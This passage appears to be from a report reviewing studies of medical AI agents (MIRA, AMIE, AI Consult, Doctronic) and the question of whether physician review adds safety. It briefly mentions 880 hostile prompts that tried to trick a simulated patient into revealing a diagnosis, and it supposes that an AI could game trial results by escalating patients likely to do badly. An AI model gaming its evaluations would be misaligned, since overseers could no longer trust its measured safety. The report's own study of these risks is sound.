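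The comparison with the hospital is weak because, according to Kather's supplement, some of the blood tests on file were routine panels with no particular relevance to the patient. An agent therefore gets credit for copying the hospital's habits, while a physician loses credit for skipping a pointless test. Simulated tests also cost nothing and harm nobody, so an agent has little reason to order fewer unless the scoring discourages unnecessary ones.

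For procedures, such as removing an appendix, the first version of the MIRA study counted only how many of the recorded procedures the agent requested. MIRA found 52.8% and the first group of physicians 37.0%. A referee noted that nothing in this measure discouraged an agent from requesting operations nobody needed. The team responded by adding a measure called the *Tversky distance*. If *m* orders match the record, *e* are extra and *o* are missing, the distance is

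1 − *m* ÷ (*m* + *αe* + *βo*),

where *α* and *β* set the penalties for the two kinds of error. A distance of 0 means a perfect match. The team made *α* twice as large as *β*. With weights of 1 and 0.5, for example, an agent with two correct orders and one extra has a distance of 0.33, while an agent with two correct orders and one missing has a distance of 0.20. MIRA came closer to the record than either group of physicians on this stricter measure too, so indiscriminate ordering doesn't explain its lead.

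### Prescribing safely

The most lopsided result in the first manuscript concerned the drugs that patients were already taking. MIRA re-prescribed 94.6% of them correctly and the physicians 5.1%. The physicians scored so low mainly because many had written "continue home meds", which any nurse would understand but the scoring counted as zero. MIRA had been instructed to list every drug. When the team gave full credit for the shorthand, the board-certified physicians departed from the record in only 11.5% of decisions. MIRA remained ahead, but most of the gap disappeared.

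Re-prescribing also consists mainly of getting a list of drugs from the patient and entering it correctly, which is a different skill from choosing a new drug. The work is tedious but valuable, particularly for patients on thirty drugs, and MIRA did it well. Its doses matched the record 95.6% of the time, and its routes of administration matched 96.3% of the time. For new treatments, the team compared both MIRA and the physicians with current guidelines, because the hospital's prescriptions from 2008 may be out of date and different hospitals stock different drugs.

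None of the original measures covered dangerous prescriptions. After the referees raised this, a board-certified physician reviewed more than 450 of MIRA's prescriptions against the patients' full data, checking for harmful combinations, allergies, doses too high for weak kidneys, risky opioid prescribing and duplicate drugs. The physician found occasional duplicates and faulty instructions but judged the prescribing safe overall. A referee thought that about 56 manually checked cases were too few for an autonomous agent, and the team extended the safety review to all the patients. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* quotes the paper's conclusion that a "small but non-zero" share of patients received recommendations that departed from best practice.

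In a hospital, a pharmacist or the ordering software would probably stop a duplicate prescription. Kather points out that a program could also block duplicate orders from an agent that uses the hospital's ordering system. A free-text chatbot can't have that safeguard. One referee counted it in the study's favour that an agent confined to a fixed menu of real drugs and tests has fewer opportunities to invent one.

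### Deciding who can go home

Every patient in the main dataset had needed a hospital bed, because MIMIC-IV holds too little information about patients sent home from the emergency department. MIRA could therefore have admitted everyone without making a mistake. At the referees' request, the team created 80 more cases, 40 of pneumonia and 40 of clots in the lung, in which some patients could safely go home. Doctors use simple scores to judge risk in both conditions, which gave the team a defensible answer for each patient.

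MIRA missed none of the patients who needed admission. That is encouraging, but as with missed escalations, it can be interpreted only alongside the opposite error, which here is the number of patients MIRA admitted unnecessarily. The team also chose the two conditions because they have scoring rules, but no such rule settles whether a frail woman with mild pneumonia who lives alone up three flights of stairs can go home.

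### Carrying out an order exactly

An agent must enter an order for the right patient as well as choose the right drug. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests this clerical side of the work with 300 tasks that physicians wrote for a virtual record with 100 patients. In one type of task, the agent must find a patient's latest magnesium level, decide whether it is low, and if so order a replacement dose according to given instructions. A program checks whether the answer or order is exactly right, so the test needs no AI judge and gives no credit for style.

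The best model in the original study, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from late 2024, completed about 70% of the tasks. That figure is out of date, because models have become far better at using software over several steps. The tasks remain useful as a minimum requirement, since an agent that gets one routine order in ten wrong should not place orders alone. Passing them is weaker evidence that an agent is ready, because each task comes with a clear instruction. The man with the scanned potassium result would be safe only if somebody had added "and check his letters" to the instruction.

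### The patient who remembers everything

Referees commented several times on MIRA's simulated patient. The patient agent speaks from a history that a doctor wrote once the story made sense, and one referee called the result a "perfect historian". A real patient with appendicitis may begin with what he ate on Sunday, deny having a fever and leave out an operation he had in 1998. Part of taking a history is turning such answers into an orderly account, and in MIRA's cases a doctor had already done this.

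To test the patient agent, the team rephrased questions from real conversations and compared 622 pairs of answers, which a physician found consistent 99.4% of the time. They searched all 933 conversations from the comparison for cases where the patient gave away the diagnosis, and found none. They also tried to trick the agent into revealing it with 880 hostile prompts, and none worked. A physician and an AI judge each labelled 1,344 remarks by simulated patients. For every condition, fewer than half of the remarks were relevant to the diagnosis, and the relevant ones were generally spread through the conversation.

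These checks rule out the simplest explanation of MIRA's score, that the patient agent told it the answer. They don't answer the referee's objection, and the patient agent's near-perfect consistency supports it. Real patients give different answers to the same question, sometimes to two doctors within the hour, and an agent that has to decide which version to believe faces a harder problem than MIRA did. The team's experiments with difficult patients come closer to answering the objection. In 480 runs, they made the patient agent deny being ill, panic, insist on having something far worse or struggle with the language, among other variations, and MIRA's accuracy remained stable. But a language model playing an anxious patient still has an orderly history to draw on.

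A later study, *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, adapts MIRA's pairing of physician agent and patient agent to models that run entirely on local computers, which would let a hospital keep its data on site. It focuses on diagnosis, without the hospital's data standards, and on whether the agent can signal how confident it is. An agent acting alone would need that signal to determine when to stop.

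MIRA's patients also never get better or worse, whatever the agent does. The agent's orders only give it more information. Each case ends at admission, before it would be clear whether a treatment such as antibiotics had worked.

### AMIE over three visits

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), also published by *Nature* in June, tests how Google's AMIE manages patients after the first visit. The patient comes back twice, and the plan has to change in response to new symptoms, test results and reactions to treatment.

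AMIE divides the work between two agents, both built on Google's Gemini models, because patients expect a reply within seconds and good planning takes longer. The *dialogue agent* talks to the patient. For each reply, it decides what to do next, then writes and revises a draft. It also keeps a running summary of the case across visits. The *management agent* works in the background and has up to a minute for each plan. It searches a library of 627 clinical guidelines, selects about six, writes four alternative plans and merges them into one, with a citation for each recommendation. The dialogue agent uses the latest plan to guide its questions.

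Liévin and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in Canada and India on 100 scenarios, 20 from each of five areas of medicine. Many involved several illnesses at once or a patient who wasn't entirely truthful. Trained actors played each patient twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, without knowing which was which. After each visit, AMIE and the physicians wrote their diagnoses and plans, and three specialists graded them without knowing the source. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the specialists' verdict was favourable, first for AMIE and then for the physicians.

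| Specialists' verdict | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall plan is appropriate | 95 / 72 | 96 / 80 | 98 / 81 |
| The treatments are appropriate | 87 / 66 | 90 / 62 | 94 / 71 |
| The treatments are precise enough | 96 / 62 | 95 / 65 | 95 / 67 |
| The tests are precise enough | 98 / 87 | 99 / 82 | 98 / 82 |

The specialists and the actors also rated AMIE and the physicians on broader aspects of management, such as monitoring and taking the patient's wishes into account. About half of these comparisons were ties. The raters preferred AMIE in a median of 47% of all comparisons and the physicians in a median of 7%.

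Liévin and colleagues summarise the result as *non-inferiority*, meaning that AMIE was no worse than the physicians. To show this in a clinical trial, researchers fix a margin in advance, such as five percentage points, and then show that any disadvantage is smaller than that. The statistical methods for AMIE mention no margin. They test whether AMIE and the physicians differ, and a small study can miss a real difference. At the third visit, for instance, AMIE avoided inappropriate tests in 88% of scenarios and the physicians in 90%. With 100 scenarios, AMIE could be several points worse and the study might not detect it. For the overall plan, "non-inferiority" is if anything too modest, since AMIE did significantly better at all three visits.

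The largest differences were in precision. An imprecise plan reads "prescribe an antibiotic", while a precise one names the drug, dose, route and duration and what to monitor. As with HealthBench Professional, some of this gap probably reflects how much people bother to write. A physician filling in a study form that no pharmacy will fill may write "antibiotic" while knowing which one to prescribe. In practice, ordering software would have made the physician choose. Liévin and colleagues list its absence among the study's limits and expect that it would improve AMIE's performance as well. An agent that issues its own orders must be precise, and the study is good evidence that AMIE can be.

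Some of the physicians may have been easy to beat. *Nature*'s peer-review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Schaekermann, 2026) includes comments from a referee who read two sample transcripts. In one, a case of rheumatoid arthritis, the referee thought the physician had jumped to a conclusion without asking enough questions, and other doctors who saw the transcript were also concerned. The referee found the physician in the second transcript much more convincing. The referee also tried AMIE and found it slow, with questions more like a medical student's than a doctor's. These comments are too little evidence to overturn the ratings of 30 specialists, but they are a reason to be cautious about the size of AMIE's lead.

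The referee also noticed that AMIE's internal notes recommended teaching a patient with depression the warning signs of heart attack and stroke, though this advice never reached the patient's plan. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge such hidden reasoning errors but haven't measured how common they are. A physician who reads the notes might catch an error before it affects the patient's care, but an agent working alone depends on its next step to filter the error out.

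### Drug questions with the label in hand

Liévin and colleagues tested drug knowledge separately with RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions based on official drug information from the United States and Britain. Pharmacists revised the questions and rated their difficulty. AMIE and a group of primary care physicians answered each question first from memory and then with access to reference material.

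| Questions | Reference material | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | No | 52.8% | 46.5% |
| Easier | Yes | 73.8% | 67.4% |
| Harder | No | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| Harder | Yes | 57.9% | 47.8% |

Only the two differences on harder questions were statistically significant. With four options per question, guessing would score 25%.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model underlying AMIE, wrote the questions, and a referee asked whether it might have favoured questions it could answer. The team kept only questions that Gemini couldn't answer without the drug's label, which should have lowered AMIE's scores from memory. They also dropped questions if Gemini, acting as a checker, didn't find the listed answer clearly correct, which may have raised AMIE's scores with the label available. These opposing effects make AMIE's lead over the physicians hard to interpret, particularly in the rows with reference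 material.

The absolute scores are more relevant to autonomy. AMIE got about four in ten of the harder questions wrong even when it could look up the answer. Those questions are meant to be difficult, and some may be badly written despite the pharmacists' revisions. The physicians did worse, but in practice they have a pharmacist to correct them. An agent that prescribes alone would need an equivalent check, or a list of drugs short enough that the harder questions rarely come up.

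### Limits that newer models remove

MIRA and AMIE both run on models that were already old when *Nature* published the studies. Liévin and colleagues give some direct evidence of how much this matters. On a public test of summarising, Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts in more than 5% of its summaries, while its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did so in 0.7%. When they reran their study entirely with simulated patients and automatic grading, AMIE's added components clearly improved history-taking by the old model but added little or nothing to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already better at conversation. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about as well as AMIE on RxQA without having its guideline library or two agents, although the researchers gave them the right drug label and AMIE had to find it.

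Gaps in knowledge, clumsy questions and slow replies are therefore poor reasons to doubt what an agent could do in late 2026. If somebody repeated either study today, an ordinary commercial model would probably match the published results and might well beat them. The restriction to text is also partly outdated, since current models can listen to a patient and look at a rash. Researchers would still have to build a test that lets them do so, and Liévin and colleagues point out that speech and video make it much harder to hide from the raters which side is the machine.

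A model may have seen the test cases in training, and this problem can get worse with newer models. MIMIC-IV is public, and a referee asked Kather's team to warn readers that GPT-4o may have seen it in training. OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data, so nobody outside the company can tell. Google has published the details of AMIE's scenarios along with AMIE's output, which is good scientific practice but means that future models may learn from them. If a model scores higher on the same cases in 2027, it could be because it is better at medicine or because it has memorized the cases.

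### Limits that only a different test removes

All 574 of MIRA's patients had one of eight serious conditions. Most people who come to an emergency department with stomach pain have none of them, and a large part of the job is recognising when nothing dangerous is going on. The study included nobody with constipation, so it can't show how often MIRA would mistake constipation for appendicitis. AMIE's scenarios cover many more illnesses, but each has a definite diagnosis and a reference plan, and the patient's story between visits mostly concerns the main complaint. A more capable model would score higher on these cases, but its score still wouldn't show how it handles the missing ones. To measure that, researchers would have to add ordinary patients in realistic proportions, including those whose diagnosis remains uncertain.

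Both studies also measure treatment against guidelines. In the AMIE study, AMIE's treatments at the third visit agreed with the guidelines in 97% of scenarios and the physicians' in 79%. Each scenario was based on two guidelines, AMIE had an agent built to search the guidelines, and some of the grades were for following and citing them. The physicians could consult the same guidelines for as long as they liked after each consultation. But the guidelines were British and the physicians worked in Canada and India, so some may have lost marks for what would be normal practice at home.

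Liévin and colleagues cite evidence that following guidelines improves care, but they also note that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do. For the man whose blood pressure stays too high on lisinopril, a guideline would support raising the dose, and an agent that raised it would get full marks from any rater who hadn't seen the letter with his potassium result. Researchers need to know what happened to the patient to judge whether a departure was wise or careless, and a simulated patient has no outcome beyond the one its author wrote.

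As a partial solution, one of MIRA's referees suggested having a clinician secretly play the part of the record system, delaying results, running out of resources and inventing plausible findings for tests the hospital never did. This would show how an agent copes when things go wrong. Kather agreed the idea was good but considered it a separate study. He also doubts that a language model could play the part reliably, because the results it invented for a patient on 26 drugs would have to be consistent with all of them.

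Neither team argues that its agent should now treat patients by itself. Kather compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot, which takes over routine tasks, in an announcement by his institute in Dresden, EKFZ for Digital Health. In his replies to the referees, he expects people to keep leading the conversation with the patient and the physical examination for the foreseeable future, while agents draft orders for a physician to approve. Liévin and colleagues state that AMIE is not ready for clinical care and call for studies with patients under appropriate safety oversight. Google has also tried AMIE with real patients, whose histories no one had cleaned up beforehand.

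## Studies with real patients

Studies of medical AI on real patients differ mainly in how close the AI came to making decisions. Depending on the study, the AI read the record after the patient had left, checked a clinician's work during the visit, interviewed the patient beforehand, or gave the clinician a finished plan. A clinician made the final decision in all of the main studies, so the AI did not have deployment authority in any of them. These studies can still show how good the AI's judgment was, and sometimes whether its advice helped.

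### Reading emergency records afterwards

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) reports six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models, which date from 2024. Five used written cases. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On five management cases, it scored a median of 89%, against 34% for doctors who had worked without AI in an earlier study.

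The sixth experiment used the records of 76 randomly chosen emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, as they appeared in the hospital's system. The model and two experienced physicians listed likely diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from the model. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

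| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Adam Rodman, one of the study's leaders, told Michigan Public that his main conclusion was that the model works with the "messy real-world data" of an emergency department (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). That is a fair reading, and it partly answers the complaint that test cases are too tidy. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record held the least information. By admission, it was only two patients ahead of the better physician. Rao and colleagues had found that models were weakest at this early stage, but they gave no partial credit and did not test doctors. Early diagnosis may be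 hard for a model and even harder for a doctor who has only the same text.

The patients' own doctors made all the decisions, and nobody acted on the model's lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, objected that a press release referred to "emergency room decisions" when the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues largely agree, calling the experiment a proof of concept and noting that emergency doctors mostly have to decide who is urgent, who can go home and what to do at once. The experiment also can't show whether the model would recognise a patient with nothing seriously wrong, because all 76 patients were admitted to hospital, as MIRA's were.

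### Checking a clinician's work in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o and reads the officer's notes as she types them. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but she can then ignore it, so she still makes every decision.

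One officer, Njeri, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She told Michigan Public (2026) that on any other day she would have missed what it meant and sent the child home. She credits the tool with the referral, after which a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had given the tool to about half of the clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

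| Type of error | Fewer errors with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 14 visits is a lot for a tool that costs a few cents per patient. The same figures imply that the graders found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and still in about 49% of visits with it. Some of those errors may be matters of opinion, since two physicians who graded the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

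Much of the benefit depended on getting clinicians to pay attention to the alerts. In the first month, officers with the tool left about as many red alerts unresolved as it would have raised for officers without it, and the reduction in treatment errors was too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% for officers without the tool. An AI that acted alone wouldn't depend on clinicians' attention, but there would also be no clinician who might notice its mistakes.

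The graders saw only the notes, and the tool prompts officers to write longer ones. An officer who had always told mothers when to bring a child back, but only now wrote it down, would appear to have improved. Patient outcomes are therefore more important, and Korom and colleagues found no clear difference in them. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no outcome recorded. Whether patients looked for help elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to do so, presumably because they had wanted a drug and got one.

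Two patients died in cases that staff reported as safety concerns. The tool raised red alerts in both cases. One patient's clinician was in the group that couldn't see alerts. The other patient died early in the rollout, when alerts did not always appear, and nobody recorded whether the clinician had seen one. No report described advice from the tool that created a new danger. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

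Three of the study's researchers from Penda then joined a mostly new team for a randomized trial at the clinics that measured mainly patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) calls the trial one of the first of its kind in the world.

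Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the tool, but not significantly, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool. In two studies of the same tool, then, better decisions on paper produced no measurable benefit to patients, partly because nearly everyone who comes to these clinics recovers within two weeks whatever the officer does.

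Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red-alert responses from the trial and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. An AI with deployment authority would carry out such advice, which an officer can disregard. However, the officers did not reliably judge when to disregard it. They followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, but the experts considered their choice to follow it or not unjustified in 72%.

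Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. In the AI group, 14 patients were hospitalized or died, compared with 17 in the other group. They estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events this rare.

### Interviewing patients before the visit

Unlike AI Consult, AMIE talks directly to patients. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess tested it at the hospital's primary care clinic between April and November 2025. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Two of the researchers, Peter Brodeur and Rodman, also worked on the *Science* study. A hundred adults with urgent but non-emergency appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their visit. AMIE took a history, checked its summary with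 the patient and offered some possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinician received the transcript and summary, then saw the patient and decided what to do. AMIE also wrote a management plan, which the researchers stored for later grading and did not show to the patient or clinician.

A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, with her own camera off. She had to stop it if any of four things happened:

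- someone appeared to be in immediate danger of harm
- the conversation with the AI caused the patient serious distress
- she saw a potential for clinical harm in what AMIE wrote
- the patient asked to stop

No supervisor stopped a chat. Zero stops in 100 chats are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, by the same rule of thumb that applied to NOHARM. Supervisors spoke up three times. One asked more about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's mistake of treating a past operation as a future one. None of these was a failure under the stopping rule, but two concerned emergencies, which an AI working alone would have to handle. After the chat, every patient talked to the supervisor, who could correct any error before it did harm.

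The clinic's staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Two patients still had to drop out during the chat because they wanted to discuss an excluded subject instead of the reason in their booking. Participants also needed a computer, since the supervisor couldn't monitor the chat on a phone, and they were younger than the clinic's usual patients. AMIE never had to send anyone to an emergency department, so the study didn't test whether it would do so when necessary.

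Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's list read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who attended their appointment. The diagnosis was in AMIE's top three for 75% of them and was its first choice for 56%. A list that includes the final diagnosis 90% of the time is useful to a doctor who is about to examine the patient. An AI that had to choose one treatment would depend much more on its first choice being right, although many conditions on such a list call for the same first step.

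The final diagnosis was uncertain for about half of the patients. In 52 cases no test had confirmed it, and it often rested on the judgment of a clinician who may have read AMIE's suggestions first. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower in the 46 cases with a confirming test, though still high. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues also found that AMIE's confidence rose during the conversations, whether or not it eventually reached the right diagnosis.

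Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's staff, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had clearly outperformed primary care physicians in the simulated visits, where both sides could only type. It had no such lead in Boston, where the clinicians could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript. Part of its earlier lead probably came from the physicians not having the examination and record they normally work with. The Boston comparison wasn't a fair test of the model either, because AMIE couldn't see the patient or the record.

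A finding of no significant difference among 98 patients doesn't establish that AMIE's plans were as safe. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are opinions about what would have happened. Google's parent company paid for the study, and many of the researchers work for Google.

Only the silent supervisor could filter AMIE's suggestions before they reached patients, so a reassuring suggestion might have persuaded someone to skip the appointment. Two patients missed theirs, one because of a rule about telehealth across state lines and the other because the symptoms had gone. Both saw a doctor later and came to no harm.

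### Giving the clinician a finished plan

Doctronic, a New York company whose AI now renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot, came closest to letting the AI make the decision. Its system of more than 100 language-model agents interviews the patient by text and writes a complete note, with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared this note with the one a clinician wrote after a video visit with the same patient, across 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth encounters from the first week of March 2025. The clinician had the AI's note beforehand, was free to use it or not, and made the final decision.

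The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of encounters, and at least one of its top four diagnoses matched in 95.4%. The treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%. An OpenAI model made all of these comparisons.

A physician then reviewed 97 encounters in which the judge had found that the first diagnoses differed. The reviewer could not be blinded, because the AI's notes were recognisable after a few pairs. The reviewer preferred the AI's note in 35 cases (36.1%) and the clinician's in 9 (9.3%). In 36 cases the two diagnoses were really the same, and in 17 there was no way to tell which was right. Counting the 36 as matches would raise diagnostic agreement to about 88%. The preference for the AI is much less certain, because it comes from one unblinded reviewer. All eight of the study's authors own shares in Doctronic.

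The figure of 99.2% is probably the weakest result, although it looks like the strongest. In one published example, a 41-year-old woman had a sore throat. The AI's note listed a virus as the most likely cause and recommended a strep test, with an antibiotic if the test was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had been diagnosed with strep on Friday, a fact missing from the AI's note, and decided to treat the woman for strep immediately. The judge called the two plans compatible, and the AI's plan would have led to the same antibiotic after a positive test. But the clinician prescribed it without waiting for a test, because of information the AI hadn't gathered. A plan that lists several tests, and a drug for each possible result, will be compatible with almost anything a clinician does. The judge's score for the overall similarity of the notes averaged only 6.1 out of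 10.

### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement with a clinician would show that the AI was right only if the clinician was always right. Suppose, for illustration, that the clinicians chose the correct diagnosis in 85% of encounters. An AI that matched them 81% of the time could then be correct in as few as 66% of encounters, if it repeated all of their mistakes and was wrong whenever it disagreed with them, or as many as 96%, if it was right whenever they were wrong.

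Hayat and colleagues summarise an earlier study at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, in which an AI intake system from the company K Health agreed with clinicians in 56.8% of 461 visits. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits, compared with 67.1% for the clinicians' recommendations. Judged by agreement alone, this system would look far worse than Doctronic's, even though it may have given better advice than the doctors.

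Another problem with Doctronic's comparison is that the clinicians read the AI's note first. A busy clinician may well adopt a plausible diagnosis that is already on the screen, and in the study that would count as independent confirmation. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". They did not follow up with the patients, so nobody knows how many got better. Their conclusion that the system can "autonomously and safely" assess patients goes well beyond what they measured.

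### What the randomized trials have tested

No known randomized trial from 2026 measured what happened to patients managed by a general medical AI alone. The trial at Penda measured patient outcomes, but clinical officers made the decisions. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) reports an 8,240-patient trial of an assistant called OrthoPilot at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, where doctors remained in charge. The trial measured the hospital's efficiency, the workload of doctors and nurses, and patients' experience.

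Other large studies randomized people among different versions of an AI and had no group that saw a clinician. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared three chatbots that help people get ready for an appointment, based on how prepared users said they felt afterwards. Google Research's *SymptomAI* assigned 13,917 people to one of five AI interviewers, for research and not for treatment. Google has also started a nationwide randomized study of conversational AI in virtual care with the company Included Health. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* presents it as the next step after small feasibility studies like the one in Boston. No results have been reported yet.

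The nearest thing to an exception is an older and much narrower trial from 2023, described by Medical Economics. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The AI did change what patients took, but someone had already diagnosed them and chosen the drug, so it handled only one of the seven steps of patient care, plus some monitoring.

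### A trial with an AI-only arm

A trial with three groups, or *arms*, would settle the matter. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a version that used written cases to compare a chatbot alone, 46 doctors with the chatbot and 46 doctors with only internet search. A version with real patients would randomly assign each patient to an arm and follow them all for weeks or months.

| Arm | Who works out the plan | Who makes the final decision |
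|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | A clinician, without AI | The clinician |
| Both | The AI and a clinician | The clinician |
| AI | The AI | The AI, except in cases it escalates |

Comparing the first two arms shows whether AI advice helps, which is what the Penda trial tested. Comparing the first and third shows whether patients do as well with the AI as under ordinary care. The second and third differ only in the clinician's involvement, so comparing them shows what that involvement adds. No study with patients so far has included the third arm, so the last two comparisons haven't been made.

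For the result to mean anything, the researchers should count patients whom the AI escalates as part of the AI arm, whoever ends up treating them. Otherwise the AI could improve its results by escalating everyone who looked likely to do badly. The patients should include some who need an emergency department and many who need no care. The people assessing outcomes shouldn't know which arm a patient was in, and the outcomes should include the harm and cost of unnecessary tests.

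The researchers would also have to fix a margin for non-inferiority, and the size of the trial depends heavily on it. If a share *p* of patients do badly under either kind of care and the margin is *d*, each arm needs roughly

15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

patients for an 80% chance of showing that the AI is not worse by more than *d*. Treatment failed for about 2% of patients at Penda. With a margin of one percentage point, each arm would need about 3,100 patients, but an AI that caused half as many failures again could still pass. A margin of half a point raises the number to about 12,300 per arm, or 37,000 for the whole trial. For hospital stays and deaths, which affected about 0.3% of Penda's patients, a margin of a tenth of a point would require some 52,000 patients per arm.

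A smaller trial could enrol sicker patients, who have more bad outcomes, which would make the trial more informative but also more dangerous. If nearly everyone recovers anyway, as at Penda, a mediocre AI can look as good as a doctor, so a reassuring result in people with colds is weak evidence that the AI can handle chest pain.

To run the AI arm, someone must also let the AI treat patients before there is evidence to support doing so. The Boston study suggests a way to begin. A physician could watch each case live, able to stop the AI but not required to approve its actions, and the researchers would report every time she stepped in. This is expensive, so it would be practical only for the first few hundred patients. That is too few to reveal rare harms, but enough to show whether the AI makes more common kinds of mistake once its orders take effect.

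## Whether a reviewing physician makes AI care safer

Most plans for medical AI leave the final decision to a physician, assuming the physician will catch the AI's mistakes. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubts that anyone with chest pain wants a language model to treat them. No known trial with real patients has compared a general medical AI working alone with the same AI under a physician's review. The evidence on what a physician adds therefore comes almost entirely from studies using written cases or actors playing patients, and much of it reflects poorly on physicians.

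### The argument for AI alone

In August 2026 *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that language models already rival or outperform physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic diseases. They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone at a task, it is also better than the two together, so a physician who corrects it will probably make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows, maybe many, by 2030.

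Emanuel argues that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a reviewing physician has very few errors to catch and many correct decisions to wrongly overturn (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). The better the AI gets, the more likely it is that a given correction is a mistake.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) gives two reasons why physicians would correct an AI badly. One is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment. About 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is *deskilling*, the loss of ability that comes from relying on a machine, which researchers have documented in doctors who use AI during colonoscopies. The essay cites chess as a precedent, because teams of people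 and computers once beat computers alone but no longer did by 2017.

Most of the evidence that AI is ahead on the five tasks is of the kinds already described. In one of the studies the essay cites, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists working on 302 of those cases did so in 15.9%. In another, which used 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system found the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that the system's tests cost $2,396 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians' tests. But the physicians in that study worked without the colleagues, textbooks and internet they would have in practice.

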